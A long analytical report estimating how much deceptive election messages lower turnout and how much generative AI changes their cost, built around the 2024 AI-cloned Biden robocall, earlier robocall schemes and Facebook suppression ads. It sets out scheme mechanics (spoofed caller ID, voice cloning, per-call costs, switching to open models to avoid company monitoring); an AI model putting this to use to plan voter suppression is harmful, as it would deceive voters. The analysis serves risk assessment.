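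It isn't clear how to apply these numbers to a real election. Halving turnout would mean a loss of 30 points where 60 per cent of people normally vote, but the experiment's absolute effect was only 5 points. Real voters have usually seen posters, news reports and campaign messages that contradict a false cancellation, and they have stronger reasons to vote than a raffle. But some of Barton's students may never have opened the email, in which case the effect on those who read it was larger than 5 points. The mock election's website had 40 page views on election day and 180 the day after, but Barton couldn't see who the visitors were, so we can't know whether misled students tried to vote late.

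### Comparing polling stations in Canada

Nobody had a list of the voters who received misdirection calls in Canada's 2011 election, so Cornwall and Kessler had to work from official results and a list of 27 ridings where people had complained.

In a simple comparison of ridings, turnout was about 1 percentage point higher in those with complaints, after allowing for the previous election's turnout, winning margin and party support. Calls that sent people to the wrong place are unlikely to have encouraged voting. More probably, the callers chose close races, which bring out more voters.

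Cornwall and Kessler therefore compared polling stations within the same riding. An average riding had more than 230 of them, some in neighbourhoods that had mostly voted Conservative in 2008 and others in neighbourhoods that had mostly voted for the opposition. A close race or a popular candidate affects the whole riding, so it has little effect on this comparison. If the callers misled opposition supporters, turnout should have fallen more at opposition-leaning stations than at Conservative-leaning ones. This gap appeared across Canada in 2011, perhaps because the opposition parties mobilised their supporters poorly, so Cornwall and Kessler tested whether it was wider in the 27 ridings.

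The turnout gap between a hypothetical polling station where everybody supported the opposition and one where everybody supported the Conservatives was 5.1 points wider in the listed ridings than elsewhere. Opposition parties had won 60 per cent of the vote in an average listed riding, so Cornwall and Kessler multiplied 5.1 by 0.6 to estimate that turnout fell by about 3 points. In a riding with 83,268 registered voters, this is about 2,500 votes, and the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 1,032 votes. The calculation assumes that the calls kept no Conservative supporters at home.

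The winner's margin was under 2,500 votes in six of the 27 ridings. Cornwall and Kessler warn against using their average to question the result in any one riding, because they did not know how many calls, if any, each riding received.

Their checks give further reasons for caution. With the later list of 77 ridings, the 5.1-point gap shrinks to 0.7, which implies a turnout loss of about 0.4 points and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Matching the listed ridings with similar unlisted ones gives gaps of between 3.5 and 7.6 points, depending on the matching procedure. They also looked at advance, absentee and mobile polls, where they expected no effect, and found no significant one. But the estimated gap there was 17.5 points with a standard error of 20.6, so the test could have missed a very large effect.

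The most worrying result comes from the 2008 election, which was held before the calls. Cornwall and Kessler repeated their analysis for the change in turnout from 2006 to 2008 and found a gap of 6.1 points in the same ridings. This estimate is less precise and narrowly misses statistical significance, but it is slightly larger than the supposed effect of the calls. They suggest that the callers may have picked ridings based on 2008 turnout. They also show that polling stations where turnout fell in 2008 tended to recover in 2011, so an existing downward trend probably doesn't explain the later drop. This defence is reasonable, but the ridings still differed from the rest of Canada before anyone called them.

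The estimate of 2,500 missing votes also has to be compatible with the number of people called. In the 2012 poll, 4 per cent of Canadians strongly agreed that they had received such a call. If the callers reached that share of the 81,390 registered voters in an average riding, they reached about 3,260 people. About three in four of them would have had to stay home because of the call, but only around 60 per cent would have voted without it. Either the calls reached a much larger share of voters in the listed ridings or the estimate is too high.

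At the other extreme, suppose that all of the roughly one million recipients implied by the poll lived in the 27 ridings. The callers would then have reached nearly half of the registered voters there, and the total loss of 27 × 2,500 = 67,500 votes would be about 7 per cent of recipients. Such concentration is unlikely, because people in 50 other ridings later reported calls too. If some recipients lived elsewhere, the loss among recipients in the 27 ridings must have been above 7 per cent. It could have been lower only if the poll missed many recipients because they forgot the call or never realised it was false. That is possible, since someone who was fooled might never find out.

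The same calculation for 77 ridings gives about 26,000 lost votes, or just under 3 per cent of a million recipients, although the turnout data are also compatible with no loss. The estimate of a million recipients is also doubtful. VoxEU's *Misinformation and elections*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, reports that Elections Canada had only 800 formal complaints from people who said they had personally received a misleading call.

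That summary describes the calls as extremely effective for the money but unlikely to work as well again in Canada, because the news coverage had made voters suspicious. If so, an effect measured when a tactic is new will be too high an estimate for later elections. The Canadian results are moderately good evidence that opposition turnout was unusual in the 27 ridings, but much weaker evidence of how many recipients stayed at home.

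### Comparing Facebook users in the United States

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, had a record of who saw which ads, unlike the Canadian researchers. In 2016 Kim's team recruited a group that resembled the US voting-age population and asked them to install a tool that recorded the ads on their screens. About 13,500 used it during the six weeks before the presidential election, and 10,441 completed a survey. Two firms then matched participants with official records of who had voted.

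The researchers identified 59,771 voter suppression ads on Facebook, all from groups that had not reported their campaign activity to the federal authorities. One of these groups was the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the fake Black activist accounts. It used Facebook's interest categories, such as Martin Luther King Jr. and African American history, to choose the audience for an ad calling for an election boycott. Kim (2018) found that seemingly non-political ads were common in the first half of 2016, perhaps to find and recruit an audience, and that suppression messages appeared nearer the vote.

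People who saw these ads differed from people who didn't, so comparing their turnout directly would be misleading. Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing, which gives each unexposed person a weight so that the unexposed group resembles the exposed group. If 60 per cent of exposed people had voted in the previous election but 50 per cent of unexposed people had, the unexposed people who had voted would count for more. The researchers balanced 35 characteristics, including race, income, education, party and voting history.

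After balancing, turnout was 67.75 per cent among unexposed people and 65.89 per cent among exposed people. The gap is 1.86 points, and the reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.2 points. A stricter comparison gave a gap of 5.7 points, but it discarded everyone without an exact match on all 35 characteristics.

The result is causal only if nothing outside the 35 characteristics affected both exposure and voting. Kim and colleagues argue that ads suit this method better than ordinary posts because users don't choose which ads they see. That removes one source of bias, but advertisers and Facebook still choose who sees each ad, and they may use information about people's interests and behaviour that the survey didn't capture. ARF, an advertising research organisation, thinks observational methods are unlikely to estimate ad effects reliably until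 platforms disclose more about how they deliver targeted ads.

The researchers tested for such bias. As a placebo test, they checked whether exposure to the ads in 2016 predicted turnout in 2012, which the ads could not have affected, and they report that their findings held up. They also ran a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain the result, and concluded that a plausible influence was unlikely to explain it.

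An estimate can pass a sensitivity analysis of this kind and still be badly wrong about the size of an effect. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that Microsoft had switched on for a random group of users while others chose it themselves. The experiment showed that the feature reduced the targeted outcome by 43 per cent. The best estimate from the self-selected users was 54 per cent, yet it easily passed the usual sensitivity test, which checks only whether a hidden factor could explain the whole effect. For a different outcome, careful use of the same methods matched the experimental result. So Kim and colleagues' estimate could be about right, but the checks don't guarantee it, and a small effect leaves less room for error than the large one in the Microsoft data.

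The estimate also depends on the comparison group. The unexposed group contained people who had seen other political ads and people who had seen none. When Kim and colleagues compared the exposed group with each of these separately, neither difference was statistically significant. Smaller groups make real effects harder to detect, so this doesn't show that the ads had no effect. But turnout was higher among people who saw ordinary political ads, so some of the 1.86 points may reflect campaigns mobilising the comparison group or choosing to advertise to likely voters. It is also unclear which comparison is right, because if nobody had bought the suppression ads, Facebook would have filled the space with other ads, which might have been political or commercial.

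The researchers also combined four types of ad: calls for a boycott, deception about voting, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from the target's own side. Only the second type gives false information about voting. A boycott call also counts as a deceptive election practice if the sender pretends to be somebody else, but many third-party promotions and attack ads are ordinary persuasion. The 1.86-point figure is therefore an average across all four types, and false information about voting might have had a larger or smaller effect on its own.

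Turnout was partly estimated. The voter files confirmed who had voted, but a missing record could mean that the person hadn't voted or that the match had failed. The researchers used a statistical model to fill these gaps. The resulting turnout rate was close to the national one, which suggests that the total is about right but doesn't show that the model classified each person correctly.

Kim and colleagues emphasize the groups the ads targeted most, for whom the estimates are far larger. Exposure was associated with a drop in turnout of 5.8 points in battleground states, 7.5 among non-White voters in those states, and 17.3 among non-White voters in battleground counties where minorities were the majority. Some of these estimates have wide confidence intervals. The 17.3-point drop is larger than the entire turnout gap between White and non-White Americans that year, which was about 12 points.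 It seems too large for a few weeks of Facebook ads, although a smaller effect concentrated in the same groups is quite believable.

Another figure, 14.2 points, appears in a media brief by Kim and colleagues. It compares exposed non-White voters in the targeted places with unexposed White voters elsewhere. The difference also reflects every other reason these two groups vote at different rates, so it should not be used in a model as the effect of the ads.

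The figure of 4.7 million lost votes also needs correcting. It is 1.86 per cent of roughly 250 million adults, which assumes that every adult in the country saw a suppression ad. If only 10 per cent did, the loss would be 465,000 votes, and if 40 per cent did, it would be 1.86 million. Before quoting any national total, an assessor should get the actual share from the replication data that Kim and colleagues deposited. Entropy balancing makes the unexposed people resemble the exposed ones, so the estimate describes the people advertisers reached, and there is no reason to expect the same effect in everyone else.

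### Experiments with ordinary political messages

When ads are lawful, researchers can freely use random assignment, which avoids bias from who sees them. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023), the largest such test, studied an $8.9 million campaign against Donald Trump by Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit. The campaign ran in five battleground states for eight months before the 2020 election. Acronym had randomly excluded some voters from its audience, so the researchers could compare 1.7 million people assigned to the ads with 288,000 who were not.

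The campaign changed average turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, and the fall among Trump leaners alone was not significant. Attacks on a candidate may therefore keep a very small share of that candidate's supporters from voting.

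These figures cover everyone assigned to the campaign, including people who never saw it. *The impact of digital advertising on turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that Facebook could match only about 60 per cent of the intended audience to its users. Dividing by 0.6 gives an effect of −0.1 points per person reached, with an interval from about −0.5 to +0.3. The people reached saw the ads an average of 754 times. Acronym had not kept its full list of people assigned to the ads, so the researchers analysed a subset that an employee happened to have saved. That subset left out voters over 55.

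Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reanalysed the data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding effects that vary between people. They reproduced the original results but also found a larger average effect that was statistically significant. They attribute the difference to the method and say it doesn't cast doubt on the original findings. With two million participants, a small effect can be statistically significant. Even in the original analysis, a change of about a quarter of a point would have been.

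Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have changed enough people's turnout to affect the election. Kim and colleagues respond to such findings by arguing that averages over a broad population hide effects on narrowly targeted groups. They have a point, because a thousand lost votes in one city would be too small to detect in an average over five states. But the 2020 experiment also found no significant effects among Black voters, Latino voters or several other groups. Both sets of results can be accurate only if suppression ads work much better than Acronym's ads did.

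For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues had political ads removed from randomly chosen users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on turnout. In official voting records, turnout was 0.9 points lower among Facebook users who kept seeing the ads than among those who didn't, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.2 points lower to 1.3 points higher. That range includes Kim and colleagues' 1.86 points, so the two results are compatible. The experiment also tested a different kind of ad, since the presidential ads mostly went to the advertiser's own supporters and their most common purpose was to ask for donations.

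Other attempts to change turnout with cheap, impersonal messages have mostly failed. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports that earlier social media experiments on turnout sometimes found small effects, or effects only under certain conditions, but more often found none. Cornwall and Kessler's review of experiments with robocalls and mass emails encouraging people to vote found no significant increases in turnout. Live calls and home visits did better.

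But messages can lower turnout even when nobody intends them to. In *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey (2024) ran an experiment with 14,000 registered voters before US midterm elections. A message designed to increase trust in elections raised it by 5 points but reduced turnout by 1.4 points. They suggest the message made moderate voters feel less needed. The experiment involved no deception, but the suggested mechanism resembles that of the 2010 Maryland robocall, which told Democrats that their side had already won.

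### Why a lie may work differently from a reminder

The failure of most robocalls to raise turnout doesn't prove that a false robocall can't lower it. Barton uses a standard model of voting to explain why. A person votes if:

***pB* + *D* > *C***

Here *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is the benefit of the preferred candidate winning, *D* is the satisfaction of voting, and *C* is the cost in time, effort and attention. Because *p* is almost zero, people vote when *D* is greater than *C*.

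A reminder raises *D* or lowers *C* slightly, so it changes the behaviour only of people who were nearly undecided about voting. It also often tells them things they already know. Barton's review of earlier experiments found that adding the polling station's location to a reminder made no significant difference. A false location could matter much more, since it can stop people who were determined to vote. A false date can do the same, because someone who believes that the election is tomorrow will turn up on the wrong day without ever having decided not to vote.

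For lies about time, place or eligibility, it helps to break the turnout effect into three parts:

**turnout effect = share who would otherwise vote × share of those who believe the lie × share of believers who don't find out in time**

If 60 per cent of recipients would otherwise vote, 10 per cent of those believe the lie and a quarter of the believers don't learn the truth before the polls close, turnout falls by 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.5 points. These numbers are invented. By the same formula, lowering turnout by 7 points would require fooling about 12 per cent of would-be voters until the polls closed. That seems high for an anonymous recording, but less so for a call that appears to come from an election agency an hour before the polls close.

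Real changes to polling arrangements show that confusion can keep people from voting. Alipour and Lindlacher, in *How Well-Intentioned Measures Have Unintended Consequences for Election Turnout*, found that assigning voters to a different polling place temporarily reduced turnout. Inattentive voters missed the deadline for requesting a postal ballot, and the change itself mattered more than the extra distance. In Berlin, Kroeper (2026) found that administrative failures on election day led some people to give up at the last minute. Neither case is quite the same as a lie, because a voter whom a caller has sent to the wrong building can still vote at their usual polling place if there is time.

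Deception might also keep fewer people from voting than the formula suggests, because most people have several sources of information about a major election, and campaigns and officials can correct a false message quickly. Some recipients get angry, like the Baltimore man who decided to vote after hearing the Maryland call. Messages that merely discourage people, without giving them a false fact to act on, work through *D*, as reminders do. The mostly small effects found in mobilisation experiments are therefore a better guide to these messages than to false polling dates.

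The type of election also matters. Mann and Haenschen argue in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* that researchers pay too little attention to how prominent an election is when they generalise about mobilisation. The same caution applies to deception, though it isn't clear whether a deceptive message would keep more people from voting in a prominent election or a minor one. People are probably easier to mislead about the date of a local election than of a presidential one, but fewer of them were going to vote in it.

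### A range for the turnout effect

The main estimates can be put side by side, with negative numbers meaning lower turnout.

| Evidence | People covered | Change in turnout, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False email, mock election of 2009 | Students sent the email | −5.3 | −13.4 to +2.8 |
| Canadian calls of 2011, 27 ridings | All registered voters in a riding | −3.0 | −4.9 to −1.2 |
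| Canadian calls of 2011, 77 ridings | All registered voters in a riding | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| Suppression ads on Facebook, 2016 | People who saw the ads | −1.9 | −3.2 to −0.5 |
| Acronym's ads, 2020 | People assigned to the campaign | −0.06 | −0.30 to +0.17 |
| All political ads on Facebook, 2020 | Users who kept the ads | −0.9 | −3.2 to +1.3 |

(The intervals for the first four rows are calculated from the published counts, standard errors or test statistics. The 77-riding row assumes that the opposition's average share was also 60 per cent there.)

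A defensible estimate is that a deceptive message lowers each recipient's chance of voting by **0 to 3 percentage points**, with 1 point as a working value. Averaging these rows would not give a meaningful estimate, because they describe different messages and groups of people.

Zero belongs in the range because the only two intervals that exclude it come from observational studies with serious selection problems. The upper end is close to the top of the interval for the 2016 Facebook ads, the only estimate for a real suppression effort in which researchers knew who had seen the messages. The longer Canadian list also implies a loss of just under 3 per cent if a million people received a call, but that figure depends on so many assumptions that the agreement may be a coincidence.

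The working value of 1 point is a judgement. It is lower than the 1.86 points for the Facebook ads because some of that gap probably reflects who saw the ads. It is higher than the results for lawful ads because a lie can stop people who had firmly decided to vote. Someone who gives more weight to the experiments could reasonably choose half a point. Not going below zero is also a judgement. An assessor who expects a scheme to provoke a backlash should allow for a gain in turnout, although none of these studies measured one.

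An assessor should also run the calculation with a 7-point drop in turnout for messages that give a false time or place, appear to come from an official source and leave little time for correction. The early Canadian estimate implies a drop of that size if a million people in the 27 ridings received a call. This tests whether the conclusions hold if the lie is much more effective, but nobody has measured an effect that large among known recipients.

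The range also needs adjusting for timing. About 69,500 people heard the whole of the Maryland message in 2010. If it lowered their turnout by 1 percentage point, it would have kept about 700 people from voting, with a range from 0 to about 2,100. But the calls began only two hours before the polls closed, when many recipients must already have voted. If four-fifths of those who were going to vote had done so, and the call was no more persuasive to the rest than it would have been earlier, the working estimate falls to about 140.

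All the messages behind the estimates in the table date from 2020 or earlier, so the range describes the baseline without generative AI. Using a higher value for AI-made messages requires separate evidence that they deter a larger share of recipients from voting. Without that evidence, the same value should be used for schemes with and without AI. If AI doubled a scheme's reach from 10,000 to 20,000 people, for instance, the number of lost votes would double whether the turnout effect was 1 percentage point or 3, but the increase would be 100 votes at 1 point and 300 at 3 points.

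## Measuring the change in cost: the New Hampshire robocall of 2024 and its predecessors

Generative AI could double a scheme's reach by making messages so cheap that the sender can afford twice as many. The robocall that imitated President Biden in January 2024 is a good test of this because investigators obtained the emails, payments and call records behind it. An assessor can compare these with the records of the Maryland calls of 2010 and the Wohl and Burkman calls of 2020, which used human voices.

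### How the calls were made

Steve Kramer, a political consultant with more than 20 years' experience of organising robocalls, commissioned the recording. The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan voting group, sued him. According to its *First Amended Complaint* (2024), in September 2023 he had already sent 300 likely Republican voters in South Carolina a call that used AI to imitate Senator Lindsey Graham's voice and asked whom they supported in the presidential primary.

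The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives a timeline of the New Hampshire scheme. On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a Texas calling company, for roughly 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, the New Orleans magician Paul Carpenter, who sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. Carpenter later told NBC News that making the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 on Kramer's behalf.

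Kramer also sent the company a list of likely Democratic voters and told it which number to show as the caller ID. The number belonged to Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the primary ballot. Kramer found the number in public campaign finance records and later said he wanted a local one because people were more likely to answer. The message told voters to save their vote for November. The FCC treated this as false information about eligibility, since voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, two days before the primary, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

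That number is uncertain. Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024) reports a statement in which Kramer said he had called 5,000 people. Lingo Telecom, a carrier that handled some of the calls, first gave the FCC records of 3,978. It later raised its figure to 13,235, which is more than the supposed total for all carriers. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) says the correction arrived too late for investigators to check. Repeated attempts to reach the same people might explain some of the differences. The coding table should list "at least 9,581" calls placed for this scheme and "unknown" for its reach.

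If 77 per cent of the calls delivered at least part of the message, as in Maryland, and each went to a different person, about 7,400 people heard it. At the working value of 1 percentage point, that means 74 lost votes, with a range of 0 to about 220. If Kramer's figure of 5,000 people is right, the working estimate is at most 50 lost votes.

### Tracing the calls

Sullivan received the first confused reply at about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the calls were due to start. She contacted the state attorney general's office the next morning. An industry consortium that traces illegal calls from carrier to carrier then found that Lingo had put many of the New Hampshire calls onto the public telephone network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. In a response dated 7 February, Life named its sister company, Voice Broadcasting, and identified Kramer as the client.

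Investigators therefore had Kramer's name within 17 days of the calls. The public learned it after 33 days, when Carpenter spoke to NBC News, and Kramer admitted responsibility two days later. Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace the call because the caller ID was false, but investigators traced it to him through the companies' records.

The false number helped the calls get through, and would have worked just as well with a human recording. US carriers have to attach a digital rating to calls on their internet-based networks, showing how far they can vouch for the number displayed. Lingo gave all 3,978 calls in its original records the highest rating, relying on a one-page form from 2021 in which Life had promised to check its customers' numbers. The FCC says this made other carriers less likely to block the calls or mark them as suspicious.

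On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying such traffic and told other carriers they could block Lingo's calls if it failed to act within 48 hours. These steps may have prevented later schemes, but the primary had been over for two weeks.

### The verdict, the fines and the civil suit

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false caller ID to defraud and cause harm. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the offence was serious. Lingo, which faced a proposed fine of $2 million, settled for $1 million in August 2024 and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

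New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, according to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). A Belknap County jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025, as reported in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had testified that he wanted to warn people about AI, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

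The League and three voters won their civil suit in November 2025, five months after the acquittal. *Report and Recommendation* (US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) explains that the acquittal didn't block these claims because they rested on different laws and a lower standard of proof. The judge awarded each voter $7,500 and banned Kramer from running similar schemes nationwide. Voice Broadcasting and Life had already settled by agreeing to a plan to prevent such calls, according to the League of Women Voters.

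As of December 2025, Kramer was refusing to pay either the $22,500 in damages or the FCC fine, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would look into further action. An assessor should record penalties imposed separately from money collected.

The civil judgment also provides little evidence about whether the call reduced turnout. Kramer never answered the suit, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as admitted. All three voters among the plaintiffs had recognised the call as a fake and voted.

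### Item by item against two older schemes

| Item | Maryland, 2010 | Wohl and Burkman, 2020 | New Hampshire, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Dictated by the consultant | Human-written | Written by Kramer, by his own account |
| Voice | An employee | An actress, for $250 or $300 | AI copy of Biden's voice, for $150 |
| Number list | The consultant's old client lists | Zip codes in eight cities | A file of Democratic voters from the 2020 primary |
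| Delivery | More than 112,000 calls; price unknown | At least 85,307 calls for $1,000 | At least 9,581 calls for about $350 or $500 |
| Concealment | No sponsor named | None | Another person's number as caller ID |
| Legal outcome | Two convictions; judgments of $1,010,000 | Pleas in two states; FCC fine of $5,134,500; New York settlement | Acquittal; FCC fine of $6 million; damages of $22,500 |

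AI directly changed only the voice. Kramer says he wrote the script himself and included one of Biden's favourite words to catch people's attention. The list was an ordinary voter file. Kramer had been a client of Voice Broadcasting since 2010, according to the League's complaint, and had used it for hundreds of projects. In the *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024), the FCC commissioner said it took only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. That fairly describes how Kramer got the recording, but delivering it also took a voter list, a calling company and a carrier that didn't check the number.

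The AI-generated voice carried much the same legal risks as a human recording. The FCC's case against Kramer concerned the caller ID, and the federal restrictions on automated calls cover any prerecorded voice. According to the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, a judge had already found that Wohl and Burkman's calls, which used an actress's voice, violated the Voting Rights Act. The New Hampshire court relied on rulings from that case when it refused to dismiss the League's suit.

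AI didn't make the scheme noticeably faster either. The recording was ready 76 minutes after Kramer sent the script, but the calls didn't begin until about 32 hours later. In Maryland, where an employee read the script, the whole process took about three hours.

It's harder to say what the scheme cost. Payment records confirm the $150, but the only source for the total is Kramer, who called it "a mere $500 investment" and said anyone could do the same. Fortune (2024) also reports his estimate of about $500. Neither account makes clear whether the $500 includes the $150. The calls cost $350, or 3.7 cents each, if it does, and $500, or 5.2 cents each, if it doesn't. Kramer was trying to show how cheap the scheme was, so the true cost may have been higher.

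Including the recording, the AI scheme cost between 5.2 and 6.8 cents per call, three to five times the roughly 1.5 cents per call for Wohl and Burkman's scheme, which used a paid actress. The AI scheme was also only about a ninth of the size, and small orders may cost more per call. Taken as a whole, it doesn't show the cheaper, faster or larger-scale deception that the Brennan Center suggested AI could make possible.

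Kramer paid $100 to $150 less for the voice itself than Wohl and Burkman did. Most of what he spent on "AI" was the fee of the person who ran the software for him, and he could have saved another $149 by using it himself.

### What a different voice might have done

Kramer could have had an unidentified speaker record the same message, as the Maryland campaign did, or hired someone to imitate Biden. The first option would have cost little, perhaps nothing if he or an employee had made the recording. But the message would have lacked the president's apparent endorsement, which was the main reason for a Democrat to take the advice seriously.

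The only figure on how much a famous voice increases response comes from Kramer himself. According to the League's complaint, he claimed that the Graham calls got four times the response of calls in a generic automated voice. He was reportedly pitching AI calls to clients at around that time, so he had a reason to exaggerate. With only 300 calls, a few extra answers could also have changed the ratio a lot. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures willingness to answer a survey, which is very different from willingness to give up a vote.

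The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a famous voice, because the Graham recording had both. A good human mimic might have achieved much of the same gain. To isolate what AI adds, researchers would need to compare an unnamed speaker, a human mimic and an AI copy delivering the same harmless message, with the permission of the person imitated. If the copy did no better than the mimic, AI's contribution would be to save the mimic's fee and the trouble of finding one.

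That fee is unknown, but if a mimic had charged $1,000, the AI recording would have saved Kramer $850, enough for about 23,000 more calls at 3.7 cents each. But he had asked for about 25,000 calls at the start and ended up with 9,581, so money probably wasn't what limited him. He also valued the resulting media coverage at $5 million, and someone who expected anything like that would hardly have abandoned the plan over a $1,000 fee.

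Finding a willing mimic might have been a bigger obstacle. Carpenter thought that Kramer worked for the Biden campaign and that an AI recording would save the candidate a trip to the studio, according to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). This was a believable reason to ask for a copy of a politician's voice. A human mimic asked to play the president in a call to voters would have had more reason to be suspicious. AI may therefore have helped Kramer find an unwitting accomplice, which matters more than the $100 or so he saved.

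The imitation also had a drawback for anyone who wanted to keep voters at home. News organisations were reporting the fake by Monday morning, and the White House confirmed the same day that Biden hadn't recorded it. Voters had most of Monday to find out before the polls opened on Tuesday. A call in an unnamed voice to fewer than 10,000 people might have received much less attention, and its effect could have lasted until election day. Quite possibly, such a call would have persuaded fewer people at first but kept just as many from voting.

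All of this assumes that Kramer would have run a scheme without AI. If he was telling the truth about wanting to warn people about the technology, he would have had no reason to make the calls without it. All the harm would then count as marginal uplift, even though the AI saved almost nothing. If he mainly wanted to keep Democrats from voting, the right comparison is with a mimic or an unnamed voice, and the uplift is much smaller and could even be negative. An assessor should calculate the uplift in both cases, because it depends on Kramer's motives and can't be determined from the price of the recording.

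### The most that free content can add

For a sender who would have acted anyway and has a fixed budget, there is a simple limit on what cheaper content can do. When the price of content falls *k*-fold, the number of messages grows by a factor of (1 − *s*/*k*) ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the budget spent on content. If content becomes free, *s*/*k* falls to zero, which leaves:

**largest possible growth in messages = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)**

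If content takes up 10 per cent of the budget, making it free allows at most 11 per cent more messages (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). Better or cheaper technology cannot raise this limit, because content cannot cost less than zero. If content takes up 50 per cent of the budget, the number of messages can double, and at 90 per cent it can grow tenfold.

The telephone schemes with known prices are near the low end:

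| Scheme | Content | Delivery | Content share | Most extra calls if content were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wohl and Burkman, lower fee | $250 | $1,000 | 20% | 25% |
| Wohl and Burkman, higher fee | $300 | $1,000 | 23% | 30% |
| New Hampshire, if the $500 includes the audio | $150 | $350 | 30% | 43% |
| New Hampshire, if it doesn't | $150 | $500 | 23% | 30% |

The New Hampshire scheme already used an AI voice, so its rows show only the savings that remained after that change. Only the Wohl and Burkman rows show how much AI could have saved a scheme that didn't use it. If their recording had cost nothing, the two men could have placed between 21,000 and 26,000 more calls. If 77 per cent of these had delivered at least part of the message and turnout among recipients had fallen by 1 percentage point, between 160 and 200 more people would have stayed at home, in addition to about 660 from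 the original calls. That harm is real, but much smaller than the drop in the price of a recording from $250 to $1 might suggest.

The actual increase could also be smaller, because a sender with a short list soon runs out of new people to call. Volume discounts, however, could push the number of calls slightly above the limit. The formula covers only the number of messages, so a more convincing voice has to be counted separately, as a change in the turnout effect.

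Legal risk makes content an even smaller part of the total cost. If Kramer had expected a 1 per cent chance of having to pay a $6 million fine, the expected cost would have been $60,000, or 120 times what he says he spent. For a sender who takes fines seriously, a small change in the chance of getting caught matters far more than saving a few hundred dollars on a recording. But fines aren't always paid. Kramer refused to pay his, and a foreign sender may not expect to pay one at all.

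### When content is most of the cost

The limit is low for robocalls because one recording can be played to any number of people. It is much higher for operations that need a steady supply of new text, such as fake news sites and networks of social media accounts, because someone has to write each article or post, while publishing it costs very little.

Musser's 2023 analysis of influence operations compares the cost of paying people to write posts with the cost of paying them to check posts written by a language model. Checking is quicker than writing, so Musser estimated that a model would save money even if only about a quarter of its output were usable. A highly reliable model would cut the cost of writing by an estimated 70 per cent. If writing makes up 80 per cent of the cost of each item, the total cost per item falls by 56 per cent, and the same budget produces about 2.3 times as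 much output. If writing makes up 20 per cent, output rises by about 16 per cent.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe the models of 2023 and assume that a person checks what the model writes. A sender who trusts a newer model enough to skip the checking could save more than 70 per cent. The same analysis found that monitoring by AI companies would add little to a propagandist's costs if open models were available, since the propagandist could switch to them.

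A real operation gives some support to the idea that text-heavy work benefits most from generative AI. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted the technology. The site produced more disinformation afterwards and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

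This is better evidence than a cost model because it shows what an operation did with the technology. But it is a before-and-after comparison, and the site might have gained staff or money at the same time. It also measures articles published, and doubling their number may hardly change reach if few people read them. Finally, the articles were propaganda rather than false voting instructions.

### Small languages and live conversation

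Translation raises content's share of the cost, even for recorded calls. Suppose a sender wants to reach 2,000 speakers of a minority language. At Wohl and Burkman's price, the calls would cost about $23, but a human recording might cost $275, or 92 per cent of the total. The formula gives a limit of almost 13 times as many calls, but there are only 2,000 people to call. Without the recording cost, the cost per call would fall from about 15 cents to just over 1 cent. A sender who would have ignored this group might now include it, so an assessor should count these people as newly reached rather than multiply the size of an existing scheme.

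Live conversation changes the calculation even more, because a person has to spend time on every call. Suppose a human caller costs $1.50 per conversation and the phone line costs 1.2 cents. "Content" then takes up more than 99 per cent of the budget, and by the formula, the same budget would cover over a hundred times as many conversations if AI eliminated that cost. In practice, the software and longer use of the line would cost something, and the sender would run out of people willing to talk. But even a tenfold increase is far more than the sender of a recorded message could gain from AI.

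### People who lack skill rather than money

The formula also leaves out newcomers who couldn't run a scheme at all before. Someone with $2,000 who doesn't know how to produce a convincing recording is limited by skill rather than price.

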